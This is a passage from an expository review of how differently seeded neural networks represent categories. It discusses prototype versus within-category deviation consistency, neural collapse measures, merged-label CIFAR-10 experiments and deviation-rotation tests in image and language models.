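Their explanation is that tighter clusters make the well-aligned prototypes count for more. Some arithmetic shows how this could work even if the deviations agree no better than before. Suppose that the part of the distances due to prototypes correlates at 0.94 between two networks, that the part due to deviations correlates at 0.3, and that the two parts vary independently. If prototypes account for 55% of the variance in the distances, the item correlation is

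0.55 × 0.94 + 0.45 × 0.3 ≈ 0.65

which is a consistency of about 0.43. If tighter clusters raise that share to 80%, the correlation becomes 0.81 and the consistency 0.66. These made-up shares come close to the measured rise from 0.44 to 0.65. Measuring within-category consistency at each dropout rate would show whether dropout also aligned the deviations.

The results at the highest dropout rate, 0.8, support the explanation. The clusters were tighter still, but item consistency had started to fall. Prototype consistency had dropped from 0.88 to 0.74, and tighter clusters do not make items more consistent if the cluster centres differ between networks.

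### Agreement over the course of training

The networks' representations were most consistent with each other after the first pass through the training images. Consistency then declined, and after about 50 of the 350 passes each network settled into its own stable geometry. Consistency and test accuracy had a correlation of −0.91 during training. Prototypes were more consistent than items from the earliest passes, but their consistency also declined, so training did not gradually bring them together. The photographs themselves probably explain the prototypes' early consistency, since trucks and cars share wheels, windows and roads whatever the starting weights.

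Longer training doesn't seem to make such differences go away. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) started pairs of small networks from identical weights and trained them on handwritten digits in opposite orders. One network learned 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other did the reverse. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs the accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but CKA, averaged over two layers, was still only about 0.86, and the networks gave different labels to about 3% of the test images. In five pairs that trained five times as long, the representations did not become more similar. When Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the frozen activations with 500 examples per digit, accuracy was practically equal for the two training orders, so the remaining differences evidently had little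 to do with which digit an image showed.

Language models may behave differently. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that differently seeded models give to the next token (a word or part of a word). After an initial phase of near-uniform predictions, the models converged sharply and then diverged sharply. All but the smaller models then slowly converged again, and larger models did so faster. The study compared outputs rather than representations, but it suggests that the steady divergence seen in small image classifiers does not occur in all networks. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found mostly consistent training dynamics across 45 new runs of language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with a few outliers.

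### Why a classification task leaves deviations free

A typical classifier computes each category's score as a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before. Only the differences between scores affect the label, and ten categories have nine independent differences. If the layer has 192 units, an item's activations can vary along 183 of the 192 dimensions without changing any of these differences. Even in the other nine, training rewards the network for giving cats a high cat score but doesn't directly reward it for placing particular cats close together.

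This explains why the within-category deviations can differ between networks, but it would let the prototypes differ almost as much. The prototypes' agreement must therefore come from something else, such as visual similarities between the categories.

Networks trained on the same labels can arrange their categories differently. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two dimensions in the layer before the scores. Trucks and cars were neighbours in every run. But in one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses, although the two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18). In two dimensions a category has little room to be near several others at once, so this set-up probably exaggerates how much the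 arrangements differ. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, by Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), shows how much the representational geometry of two networks can differ even when they compute exactly the same function. The proofs concern networks with a single hidden layer. Adding a unit whose outgoing weights are zero changes the geometry of the layer but not the output. One can also replace a unit with two copies that split its outgoing weights between them. With the common ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, one can double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. This doubles the unit's activation, so the unit counts for more in every distance.

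Combining such changes can bring a sufficiently wide network's correlation with any chosen geometry arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 without changing its function, as long as the test inputs are not too numerous for their dimension. A thousand CIFAR-10 photographs normally meet this condition, because each has 3,072 colour values. But for 1,000 photographs, the proof guarantees the full range of correlations only when the network has 499,499 more units than the function needs. Real networks are far narrower, so the theorem doesn't predict how much ten trained copies will differ.

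Training also favors some of these networks over others. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the versions with the smallest weights all have the same geometry, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. A penalty on large weights pushes training toward these versions. Mehrer and colleagues used a small penalty, and substantial differences between their networks remained.

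*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two models have more labels than dimensions and give nearly the same scores to all labels, including very unlikely ones, their last representations must be close to linear transformations of each other. Similar probabilities are not enough, because a score can change a great deal while its probability stays close to zero. A language model with tens of thousands of tokens can have more labels than dimensions, but a classifier with ten labels and 192 units does not. The within-category deviations in Mehrer and colleagues' networks may therefore be free to differ largely because there are so few labels.

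### How far the result carries

The last layer of All-CNN-C has ten feature maps, one per category, and the network averages each map over the image to get that category's score. The truck map in one copy therefore corresponds to the truck map in every other copy, whereas units in other layers have no such counterparts. The prototypes in this layer differ mostly in how strongly one category activates another's map, as dogs might activate the cat map. These confusions probably depend more on the photographs than on the seed. The positions of the activations within a map can vary, because the score depends only on the map's average.

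Some of the contrast between 0.44 and 0.88 may be specific to this layer, but probably not all of it, because prototypes also agreed well in earlier layers, whose 96 or 192 maps have no assigned categories.

Mehrer and colleagues also checked their result on ten copies of AlexNet, a larger network, which they trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on 1,000 larger images from the CIFAR-10 categories. Item consistency again fell with depth, reaching a minimum of 0.62 in the first of the fully connected layers near the end, but it rose to 0.84 in the layer just before the output. This confirms that seeds matter in a network that neuroscientists use, although the differences were smaller than in All-CNN-C and were not greatest at the end. Mehrer and colleagues compared prototypes with within-category distances in All-CNN-C, not AlexNet, so the AlexNet results support the finding of disagreement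 more than its explanation.

*Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) supports the same conclusion without using distance matrices. It used an algorithm to group images by their activations in two larger networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, each trained three times with different seeds. At each layer, the overall quality of the clusters was similar across runs, but which images were grouped together varied substantially. In ResNet-50, the runs agreed comparatively well in the first and last layers.

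How similar two networks with different seeds look can also depend on the measure. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compares pairs of BERT language models that differ only in their seed. With a version of canonical correlation analysis, changing the seed could make more difference than even a large change in layer depth. With CKA, layer 7 of one model was closer to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 or 10 of its own model. Because CKA favours the directions of greatest variance, it may miss disagreement about smaller deviations.

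Peng, Chow and Palmeri (2026) argue in *Exploring Individual Differences in DNN Representations* that a difference between networks is meaningful only if it exceeds a baseline of incidental variation. In earlier work, they used variation from starting weights and training order as that baseline. In the new study, they compared 19 models of various designs, using slight alterations of the images and fresh samples of images as baselines. For most pairs of models, the difference between models was larger than either baseline, especially when the designs were very different. Comparing one copy of each of two designs cannot show whether their difference exceeds the variation between seeds. Mehrer and colleagues therefore recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment and testing several of each kind.

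### Scoring agreement image by image

A single consistency score doesn't show which photographs the networks represent differently. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, give each image its own score. In each network, they take the inner products of the image's representation with the representations of all the images, and the score is the cosine between the two resulting lists. A high score means the image is related to the others in a similar way in both networks.

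They applied this to pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights. CKA in the layer before the class scores was above 0.9, which by itself suggests that the networks are nearly interchangeable. Most images scored highly, but about 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85. The two networks disagreed most often about the labels of these images, and usually at least one label was wrong. The disagreement between seeds is thus uneven across images, and some of it concerns images near the boundary between two categories.

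Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, extend the idea from pairs to whole groups of networks. Their method brings all the networks into one shared space:

1. Add zeros to the narrower activation tables so that all have the same number of columns, and average the tables to get a first template.
2. Use Procrustes alignment to rotate each network's points as close to the template as possible.
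3. Average the rotated tables to get a new template, and repeat from step 2 until the template stops changing.

The final template is the barycentre, or average shape, of the group. The learned rotations then carry new images into the shared space, where the agreement score of image j is

S(j) = average over all pairs of networks of cos(y, y′)

with y and y′ the vectors of that image in the two networks. Unlike Kolling and colleagues' score, S(j) doesn't depend on which other test images are in the set. Saha and colleagues learned the rotations from 45,000 ImageNet photographs and scored another 5,000. Their main group had 21 networks of different designs, so its scores reflect more than the seed.

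Agreement correlated strongly with prototypicality, which is how close an image lies to its category's prototype. Images with high scores were clear, typical views of their subject, and those with low scores tended to be cluttered or ambiguous. Agreement was also higher when more of the networks gave an image the same label.

If prototypes match across networks but deviations do not, the networks' representations will almost automatically be more similar for typical images. Suppose two aligned networks share a prototype of length 4, and an image's deviations in the two networks are perpendicular to the prototype and to each other. If both deviations have length 1, the cosine between the image's two representations is 16/17, or 0.94. If both have length 4, it is 16/32, or 0.5. The more typical image, which has the shorter deviations, scores higher even though the deviations are equally unrelated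 in both cases. Subtracting the prototypes before calculating the cosines would show whether the way an image differs from its category's average is also more similar across networks for typical images.

Another test by Saha and colleagues shows that deviations are not arbitrary. They took the vector for each of the 5,000 photographs in one network and found the nearest vector in another. It belonged to the same photograph in 64% to 87% of cases, depending on the network. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so there were about five test photographs in each, and matching by prototype alone would find the right one about 20% of the time. The networks must therefore share a good deal about individual photographs. This fits the theory that many labels leave networks less freedom than ten labels do. However, this test is easier than RSA, since the right photograph only has to be nearer than the others.

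Agreement scores showed no significant relationship with how memorable, nameable or recognisable people found an image. The human ratings came from another collection, THINGS, with 1,854 kinds of object, and Saha and colleagues used the rotations they had learned on ImageNet. In a separate check, when they left a category out of the alignment, its agreement scores were largely unrelated to the scores it received when they included it. Scores for THINGS objects with no counterpart in ImageNet may therefore have been unreliable, which makes the lack of a significant relationship weaker evidence than it seems.

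### Differences in behaviour

Networks with similar overall accuracy can also respond differently to particular images. In *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture and training*, Fung, Murty and Rahnev (2025) trained networks on three tasks: recognising objects, recognising digits and judging the orientation of a striped patch. For each design, they trained as many copies as there were people in a matching human experiment (36, 60 and 20), varying only the starting weights. The copies reached similar accuracy on validation images, but on new images some were reliably better than others, and some consistently favoured particular responses. The average image-by-image correlation between two copies' responses ranged from 0.20 to 0.84, depending on the behavioural measure.

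*Human-like individual differences emerge from random weight initializations in neural networks* compares individual people with copies of a network that differ only in their random seed. It used the accuracy, confidence and response times of 60 people in a digit task, and 60 copies of each of three network designs. Some copies consistently matched particular people better than other copies did. A copy that resembled someone on one measure tended to resemble the same person on the others, and using these matches improved predictions of that person's responses.

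These behavioural results do not show which level of the representation is responsible. A deviation towards another category's prototype can change a label or lower a network's confidence, but a deviation in a direction that does not affect the scores changes neither. Networks trained from two seeds could therefore behave almost identically even if their within-category distances differ greatly.

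## Classifiers trained on merged labels

Copies of a network that differ only in their seed agree more about prototypes than about deviations, and long training can shrink a classifier's deviations almost to nothing. Both observations might suggest that deviations are mostly noise. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether such small deviations still carry information. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, trained a network on the five labels, and looked for the original classes in the remaining deviations.

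### Neural collapse

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes three families of image classifiers trained on seven image collections. Training continued for 300 or 350 passes through the images, well beyond the point where the networks labelled practically every training image correctly. In the layer just before the category scores, the within-category deviations shrank towards zero and the category prototypes approached an evenly spaced arrangement. Papyan and colleagues named this neural collapse.

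The even arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame. After subtracting the grand mean, all prototypes have the same length, and every pair is separated by the same angle, the widest possible. Two prototypes lie at opposite points, three at the corners of an equilateral triangle and four at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With C categories, the cosine between any two centred prototypes is −1/(C − 1), which is −0.25 for five categories.

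However, an average cosine of −1/(C − 1) is not evidence of collapse. Centring alone pushes cosines below zero, as with the emotion prototypes, and if the centred prototypes all have the same length, their average cosine is −1/(C − 1) regardless of their arrangement. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) makes this point and withdraws earlier claims that relied on such averages. A test for collapse has to check whether the individual cosines are equal, as Papyan and colleagues did.

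Yang and colleagues used one measure for the deviations and another for the prototypes. Let Σ_W be the average of ddᵀ over all items, where d is a deviation, and let Σ_B be the average of (p − m)(p − m)ᵀ over all categories, where p is a prototype and m the grand mean. The first measure is

NC1 = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and † is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B in the directions where the prototypes differ and is zero in all others. NC1 therefore divides the spread of the deviations by the spread of the prototypes. For two categories on a line, with prototypes at −2 and 2 and deviations of 1 in either direction, NC1 is ½ × ¼ = 0.125. If the deviations shrink to 0.1, NC1 falls to 0.00125.

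The second measure is

NC2 = ‖ MMᵀ/‖MMᵀ‖ − (I − 11ᵀ/C)/√(C − 1) ‖

where M has one row per centred prototype, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. The first term is the table of inner products between the prototypes, scaled to size 1, and the second is the same table for a perfect simplex. Complete collapse makes both measures zero.

NC1 can also be zero when the deviations are not, because it only measures deviations along directions in which the prototypes differ. Five prototypes differ in at most four directions. In ResNet-18, the network Yang and colleagues mainly used, the layer before the scores normally has 512 units, so deviations along at least 508 directions have no effect on NC1.

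### What complete collapse would leave to compare

If collapse were complete, every item would coincide with its prototype. Song, Tan and colleagues point out in *Unveiling the Dynamics of Information Interplay in Supervised Learning* (2024) that similarities between items then reduce to similarities between category centres. The distance matrix would contain zero for pairs with the same label and one fixed value for all other pairs. Cats would be as far from dogs as from trucks. The prototypes would show only that the labels differ, and the deviations would all be zero.

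With RSA, the item distances of any two fully collapsed networks with the same labels would correlate perfectly, regardless of design. The correlation for prototypes would be undefined because all the distances would be equal. Real prototypes are never spaced exactly evenly, and a correlation ignores the overall size of the differences between distances, so tiny departures from even spacing can determine the whole score. In Mehrer and colleagues' networks, the remaining unevenness was largely the same across seeds.

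Most theories of neural collapse assume that training can place each item's activation vector anywhere, so the predicted result depends only on the labels. In a real network, similar images tend to produce similar activations, so the content of the images could also affect the result.

### Ten classes under five labels

Yang and colleagues merged the classes by their position in the list, which produced mostly unrelated pairs: airplane and dog, car and frog, bird and horse, cat and ship, deer and truck. They trained ResNet-18 on these five labels. When they calculated NC1 and NC2 for the merged categories, both behaved as in earlier studies of collapse.

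They then calculated a class-distance matrix for the ten original classes:

D(i, j) = average of ‖x − y‖² over items x of class i and y of class j

Subtracting the average of D(i, i) and D(j, j) from D(i, j) gives the squared distance between the prototypes of categories i and j, by the formula for average distances. If airplanes and dogs had collapsed to a single point, the entries of D within and between those two categories would all be zero.

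Yang and colleagues drew the matrix as a heat map, with darker squares for smaller distances. The diagonal, which compares each class with itself, darkened first. Two parallel lines, which compare the classes that share a label, darkened later. So the network grouped the images by their original class before it brought the merged classes together. At the end of training the diagonal was still clearly darker than the two lines, so airplanes and dogs had moved close together but kept separate prototypes.

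Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, randomly splitting each class in two and training on 20 labels, and found a similar order. The activations first formed ten clusters, one per original class, although nothing in the labels linked the two halves of a class. The labels later weakened these clusters but did not erase them.

DenseNet-121 also kept the merged classes apart, but VGG-18 was an exception. Its three dark lines appeared at almost the same time and were about equally dark. Yang and colleagues have no explanation for this. The strength of the effect also depended on the learning rate and on weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

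### Recovering the original classes

To measure how much class information remained, Yang and colleagues used a cluster-and-probe test:

1. Take the activations of the training images in the network that learned five labels. Within each merged category, reduce them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
2. Divide each merged category into two groups with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. This gives ten provisional labels.
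3. Train a linear classifier to predict the provisional labels from the original activations.
4. Test it on new images with the ten true labels. Since the groups have no names, try the possible matches between groups and classes and keep the best.

The classifier reached more than 93% accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Someone who knew only the merged label would guess between two classes and be right about half the time. Choosing the best match cannot explain the difference, because randomly formed groups would still score close to 50% with 10,000 test images.

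The test images may have been less collapsed than the training images, since Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that collapse on training images does not carry over to test images. But the provisional labels came from the training images, so the original classes must also have been recoverable from the small deviations in those images' representations.

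How well a network separates classes that share a label also depends on which classes they are. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the 20 official categories of CIFAR-100, each of which contains five similar classes. In one vehicle category, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed but lay apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed. When the researchers instead grouped the 100 classes into 20 categories at random, the classes within each category separated much better.

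*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) analyses networks trained on broad labels and concludes that they hardly learn to detect subclasses. In its theory, all members of a category share a common feature, which the network learns faster than any subclass feature because it appears more often. Unlike bicycles and motorcycles, airplanes and dogs have few features in common, so a network that has to give them the same label probably needs to recognise each separately. This may reconcile the theory with the experiment, which seems to contradict it.

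### Why item scores miss small deviations

A comparison of whole items can overlook information like this. Suppose five merged categories have evenly spaced prototypes, 10 apart. Each category contains two hidden classes whose prototypes are 0.4 apart, and the items in each hidden class have a spread of 0.01.

| Source of scatter | Average squared length |
|---|---|
| Merged prototypes around the grand mean | 40 |
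| Hidden prototypes around the merged prototype | 0.04 |
| Items around the hidden prototype | 0.01 |

The deviations from the merged prototypes make up only 0.12% of the total scatter, but 80% of that 0.12% comes from the hidden classes. If a second network had the same merged prototypes and equally small deviations, linear CKA over all items would exceed 0.9999 even if the two networks' deviations were unrelated. An analyst could easily conclude that the networks were identical even if only one of them separated airplanes from dogs.

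The analyst can fix this by subtracting the merged prototypes and comparing the deviations separately, with a measure that ignores overall scale. Deviations of 0.2 then count as much as deviations of 200. If some categories spread much more than others, the analyst can also rescale each category so that the widest one does not dominate.

A stronger correction rescales every direction by the amount of variation in it. The Mahalanobis distance does this:

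squared distance = (x − p)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − p)

where Σ is the covariance of the deviations, pooled over categories. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use this distance to recognise images unlike those a network was trained on. It can bring out a distinction that lies in a weak direction, but it also amplifies noise in other weak directions. In the example, where the hidden classes may well account for the strongest directions, it would make them count for less. Simple rescaling is therefore a better first step.

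### Could the clustering have created the classes?

k-means will divide any cloud of points into two groups if asked to, and t-SNE can make gaps look larger than they are. Yang and colleagues also knew in advance that each merged category contained two classes. Distinct-looking clusters would therefore be weak evidence by themselves.

Abrahao shows that better separation than shuffled categories is weak evidence of linguistic structure. In a study of language models, k-means categories were far better separated than randomly shuffled ones. But artificial point clouds with the same covariance and no linguistic structure reproduced most of this separation, and the real categories were only 1.1 to 1.75 times better separated. This was a strict comparison, because the clouds' covariance came from the real data and so already reflected some of the category structure.

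The evidence for hidden classes in CIFAR-10 is stronger, because Yang and colleagues checked the clusters against true labels that the clustering did not use. The class-distance matrix involves no clustering. For artificial data, Yang and colleagues also summarise it as the ratio of the average D(i, j), for different classes with the same label, to the average D(i, i). A ratio near 1 means there is no hidden structure. In the example above, the ratio is 0.18/0.02 = 9.

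Both checks require labels for the hidden classes. Without them, the analyst could at least check whether the same clusters appear in networks trained from other seeds. The clusters may differ, since *Probing clustering in neural network representations* found that which images were grouped together varied substantially between seeds.

### Would longer training erase them?

The hidden classes might also disappear with more training. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 1,000 passes, and the diagonal of the class-distance matrix remained distinct. The one merged category they plotted still formed two clusters. They conclude that the structure survives a normal amount of training, but whether it would survive longer training remains unknown.

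Their theoretical result does not settle this either. It concerns a network with one hidden layer and data from four well-separated clusters, two per label. They prove that after a certain number of training steps, two items from the same cluster are very likely to be much closer in the hidden layer than two items with the same label from different clusters. This happens because the units respond more strongly to what a cluster's items have in common than to the noise in individual items. The proof covers a limited number of steps and requires the number of items to be much smaller than the cube root of the number of input values. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so this would mean far fewer than 15 images.

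*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) found that much longer training did weaken this kind of structure. The study trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial languages. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs described a colour and a shape, and the label was the combination, such as "red circle". The study used RSA to compare the activations with two ideal matrices, one that counted shared attributes and one that recorded only whether the labels matched.

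After about 30 passes, the activations closely matched the attribute matrix, with correlations near 1 in some models. By 10,000 passes, they matched the attribute matrix less and the label matrix more, especially in the larger models. A red circle was no longer much closer to a red square than to a blue star. In the other two languages, some of the attribute structure remained at the end.

These results make it plausible that ResNet-18's hidden classes would fade too, but the two experiments differ. The colours and shapes relate items with different labels, so the prototypes lost information. The difference between airplanes and dogs is in the deviations, because the two classes share a label. The numbers of passes also aren't comparable, because 10,000 passes through 800 inputs total 8 million examples, while 1,000 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images total 50 million.

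Larger image classifiers also learn broad distinctions first. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained ResNet-50 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. After 6 passes, the network had reached 95% of its best accuracy at telling apart three broad groups: animals, artifacts and everything else. It took 64 passes to reach the same level for random groups of the same sizes. They then compared the distances between classes with distances in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. The correlation peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. Two networks could therefore differ in their prototypes just because one had trained for longer.

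### How far current models collapse

*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) proves that the best possible solutions for regularized ResNets and transformers approach collapse as the networks become deeper. Training does not always find the best possible solution, but in the paper's experiments with image classifiers, deeper networks did collapse more.

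The training algorithm makes a large difference. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, ran about 3,900 training runs with small image classifiers. They compared several optimizers, the rules that update a network's weights, including SGD, Adam and AdamW. AdamW differs from Adam in applying weight decay separately from the rest of the update. In one comparison, on photographs of clothing, the results were:

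| Optimizer | Final NC1 | Change in NC1 since the start | Final NC2 | Change in NC2 since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 | −99.3% | 0.29 | −63.0% |
| Adam | 0.04 | −99.5% | 0.29 | −63.9% |
| AdamW | 0.20 | −97.2% | 0.54 | −32.4% |

They conclude that AdamW does not produce neural collapse. With AdamW, the within-category deviations still became much smaller relative to the prototypes, but the prototypes remained far from evenly spaced. Deviations can therefore shrink without the prototypes becoming evenly spaced, and prototypes can keep information about how categories are related after most of the within-category variation has gone. Collapse also has no clear threshold, because its measures level off above zero in realistic training.

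Within-category deviations remain larger on difficult tasks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that even in Papyan and colleagues' experiments, the ratio of within-category to between-category variance was about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence that the deviations vanish in ResNet-50 on two image collections or in the language model BERT on two text collections, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

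Some networks have too few dimensions to space their category prototypes evenly. Kim and Yoon point out that a simplex with 1,000 categories needs 999 dimensions, but the last layer of ViT-B, a widely used image transformer, has only 768. Its prototypes for the 1,000 ImageNet categories therefore cannot all be equally far apart.

### What the remaining variation contains

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and its deviations stay large. Abrahao argues that they have to, because they store information about the context. Suppose a category contains only the tokens "Monday" and "Friday", and the context determines which one comes next. The model's output layer calculates a weighted sum of the activations, so it can change its preference between the two tokens only if the activations change. For a category of two tokens, Abrahao proves that

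average squared deviation ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

Here q is the average probability of the first token, I is the information that the context provides about which of the two tokens comes next, and R is an upper limit on the length of the difference between their output weights. If the context provides any such information, the deviations cannot be zero.

Abrahao then tested a related prediction on larger categories in four language models, averaging the activations for each token over all the positions where that token came next. These averages were more widely spread in categories where the context provided more information about the choice of token. With more than ten categories, the rank correlations were between 0.58 and 0.85. The total variation within a category was not consistently related to this information, probably because most of that variation reflects other aspects of the context.

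In the Pythia family of language models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand training steps and fell to between 5% and 7% by the middle of training. In four of the six model sizes, it then grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. This differs from the pattern that the artificial languages would suggest.

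## Rotating deviations around their prototypes

Deviations can determine which category a classifier assigns to an item even when they barely affect a comparison of whole items. Avidan and colleagues tested this by changing only the directions in which the deviations point, keeping every prototype and every within-category distance the same. They then measured how often a simple classifier still assigned the right category.

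They used stored activations from 36 trained networks: 15 for images, 3 for sounds and 18 for language. Their main example is DINOv3 ViT-7B, an image network with about 7 billion weights, trained on unlabelled images. Its activation vectors have 4,096 units, and the test images come from ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

### The prototype classifier

A prototype classifier needs no training beyond averaging. It gives item x a score for each category c,

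score(c) = x · u(c), with u(c) = p(c) / ‖p(c)‖

and picks the category with the highest score. The vector u(c) is the prototype scaled to length 1, so a category gains nothing from having a long prototype. Avidan and colleagues leave each item out of its own prototype's average. They also standardise every unit beforehand, which moves the grand mean to zero.

Two quantities describe the deviations of a category. If p is its prototype and s its spread (the average squared length of its deviations), then

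R² = s / ‖p‖²

σ(c)² = average of (d · u(c))² / s

R is the class radius, the typical length of a deviation divided by the length of the prototype. σ(c)² is the share of the deviation variance that lies along the prototype of category c, where c can be the category the deviations come from or any other. For example, if a prototype has length 10 and the deviations around it typically have length 15, R is 1.5. If those deviations typically have a component of length 3 along the prototype of c, σ(c) is 3/15 = 0.2, so 4% of their variance lies along that prototype.

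### A baseline in which deviations ignore prototypes

Avidan and colleagues first calculated how accurate the classifier would be if prototypes and deviations were unrelated. In this baseline model, each of the w entries of a prototype is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The entries of the deviations are random too, but R times as large.

A prototype then has a length of about √w. An item's score for its own category is √w plus a random amount with standard deviation R. Its score for any other category has mean 0 and variance 1 + R², where the 1 comes from chance overlap between the two prototypes. The classifier is right if the item's own category beats all C − 1 others, so

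accuracy = average over z of Φ( (√w + Rz) / √(1 + R²) )^(C − 1)

Here z is a standard normal number and Φ(t) is the probability that such a number is below t.

For DINOv3, √w is 64 and C is 1,000. At a radius of 1.5, the item's own score is typically about 36 standard deviations above the average rival's, while the highest of 999 random rivals typically reaches only 3.2. At 4.3, the largest radius in DINOv3, the item's own score is still 14.5 standard deviations above. Accuracy falls to about half only when R reaches 20. Deviations affect accuracy so little because they are spread over many directions. A deviation 1.5 times as long as the prototype contributes only 1.5/64, or about 2% of the prototype's length, in a typical direction.

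The real network behaved differently. Its accuracy averaged 85.5% and fell from 100% to 61% over the narrow range of observed radii, 0.4 to 4.3. Accuracy also varied widely among categories of nearly the same size, from 61.8% to 99.6% for the 89 categories with radii between 1.2 and 1.3. Under the baseline model, they could differ by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

### Inflation and rotation

To find the cause, Avidan and colleagues altered the stored vectors in three ways. Inflation multiplies every deviation by the same factor a, so p + d becomes p + ad. Deviation rotation replaces p + d with p + Od, where O is a random rotation chosen separately for each category. This preserves the prototypes, the radii and all distances within categories. Full rotation also turns each whole category around the origin, which scrambles the arrangement of the prototypes.

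| Change to the DINOv3 vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| Inflate deviations without limit | 39.2% |
| Rotate deviations | 100% |
| Rotate deviations, then inflate without limit | 0.1% (chance) |

After deviation rotation, accuracy stayed near 100% until the radius was far beyond its real range, then declined roughly as the baseline formula predicts. The average squared error from the formula was 0.00126, a typical gap of 3.5 percentage points. Full rotation changed this curve by only about 0.4 points. Deviation rotation also brought average accuracy to at least 99.9% in all twelve networks for which Avidan and colleagues list the figure, including sound and language models.

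Accuracy is still 39.2% when deviations are inflated without limit, so deviations carry category information of their own. With a large enough factor, the prototype's contribution to the item becomes negligible, and the classifier is correct only if the deviation alone points more towards the item's own prototype than towards any of the 999 others. If deviations are distributed symmetrically, the maximum accuracy is about 50% rather than 100%. Deviations average to zero, so half of them would point away from their own prototype, and the classifier would nearly always get those items wrong.

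One likely reason for this alignment is that items differ in how strongly they show their category's features. A clear photograph of a leopard would lie farther from the origin along the leopard prototype than a murky one, so the difference between them would point along the prototype.

Avidan and colleagues conclude from the full rotation that the arrangement of the prototypes plays a minor role in accuracy. However, they scrambled the prototypes only after rotating the deviations, which had already removed all errors at ordinary radii. The test therefore doesn't show how much the arrangement matters in the original network, where deviations do point towards other prototypes.

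### Own prototype and rivals

In 930 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, the deviations varied more along the category's own prototype than along any other category's. The classifier was right 87.4% of the time in these categories and 60.1% in the remaining 70. After their own category's prototype, the deviations usually varied most along the prototypes of a few rival categories.

The rivals are easiest to recognise in Qwen3-32B, a language model that predicts the next word. Avidan and colleagues ran it on TinyStories, a collection of short synthetic children's stories, and used 320 common words as categories. An item is the activation vector just before the word appears, and forms such as "say" and "said" count as one word. These are some of the strongest rivals, with examples from DINOv3 for comparison:

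| Model | Category | Strongest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | happy | excite, proud, glad, surprised, curious |
| Qwen3-32B | forest | park, garden, grass, world, sky |
| Qwen3-32B | smile | reply, nod, say, think, tell |
| DINOv3 | leopard | snow leopard, jaguar, cheetah, impala, tusker |
| DINOv3 | king crab | Dungeness crab, rock crab, hermit crab, plate, American lobster |

A rival doesn't have to resemble the category. Crabs and plates look different but often appear together in photographs, and a picture of a crab on a plate presumably deviates towards "plate". "Smile" and "say" mean different things but fit similar places in a story.

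In Qwen3-32B, the word's own prototype was among the three strongest directions for 217 of the 320 words. On average, deviations varied about as much along the strongest rival as along the word's own prototype, while in DINOv3 they varied twice as much along the item's own prototype as along the strongest rival.

Accuracy depends mostly on a few rival categories. When Avidan and colleagues restricted the DINOv3 classifier to the right category and its six strongest rivals, accuracy came within 3% of its value with all categories, and 37 rivals brought it within 1%. They also picked rivals by the distance between prototypes instead of by the deviations. Across the 36 networks, both methods needed a median of 14 rivals to come within 5%. To come within 1%, the method based on deviations needed 54 and the one based on prototypes needed 87. Picking by prototype distance therefore finds the main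 rivals about as well as picking by deviations, but misses more of the minor ones.

### How much the 100% figure proves

Deviations in directions that don't affect a classifier's scores can't cause errors. For the prototype classifier, these are the directions perpendicular to every prototype, so its errors must involve deviations along prototypes, and no experiment is needed to show this. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) derives a similar result for classifiers that choose the nearest prototype.

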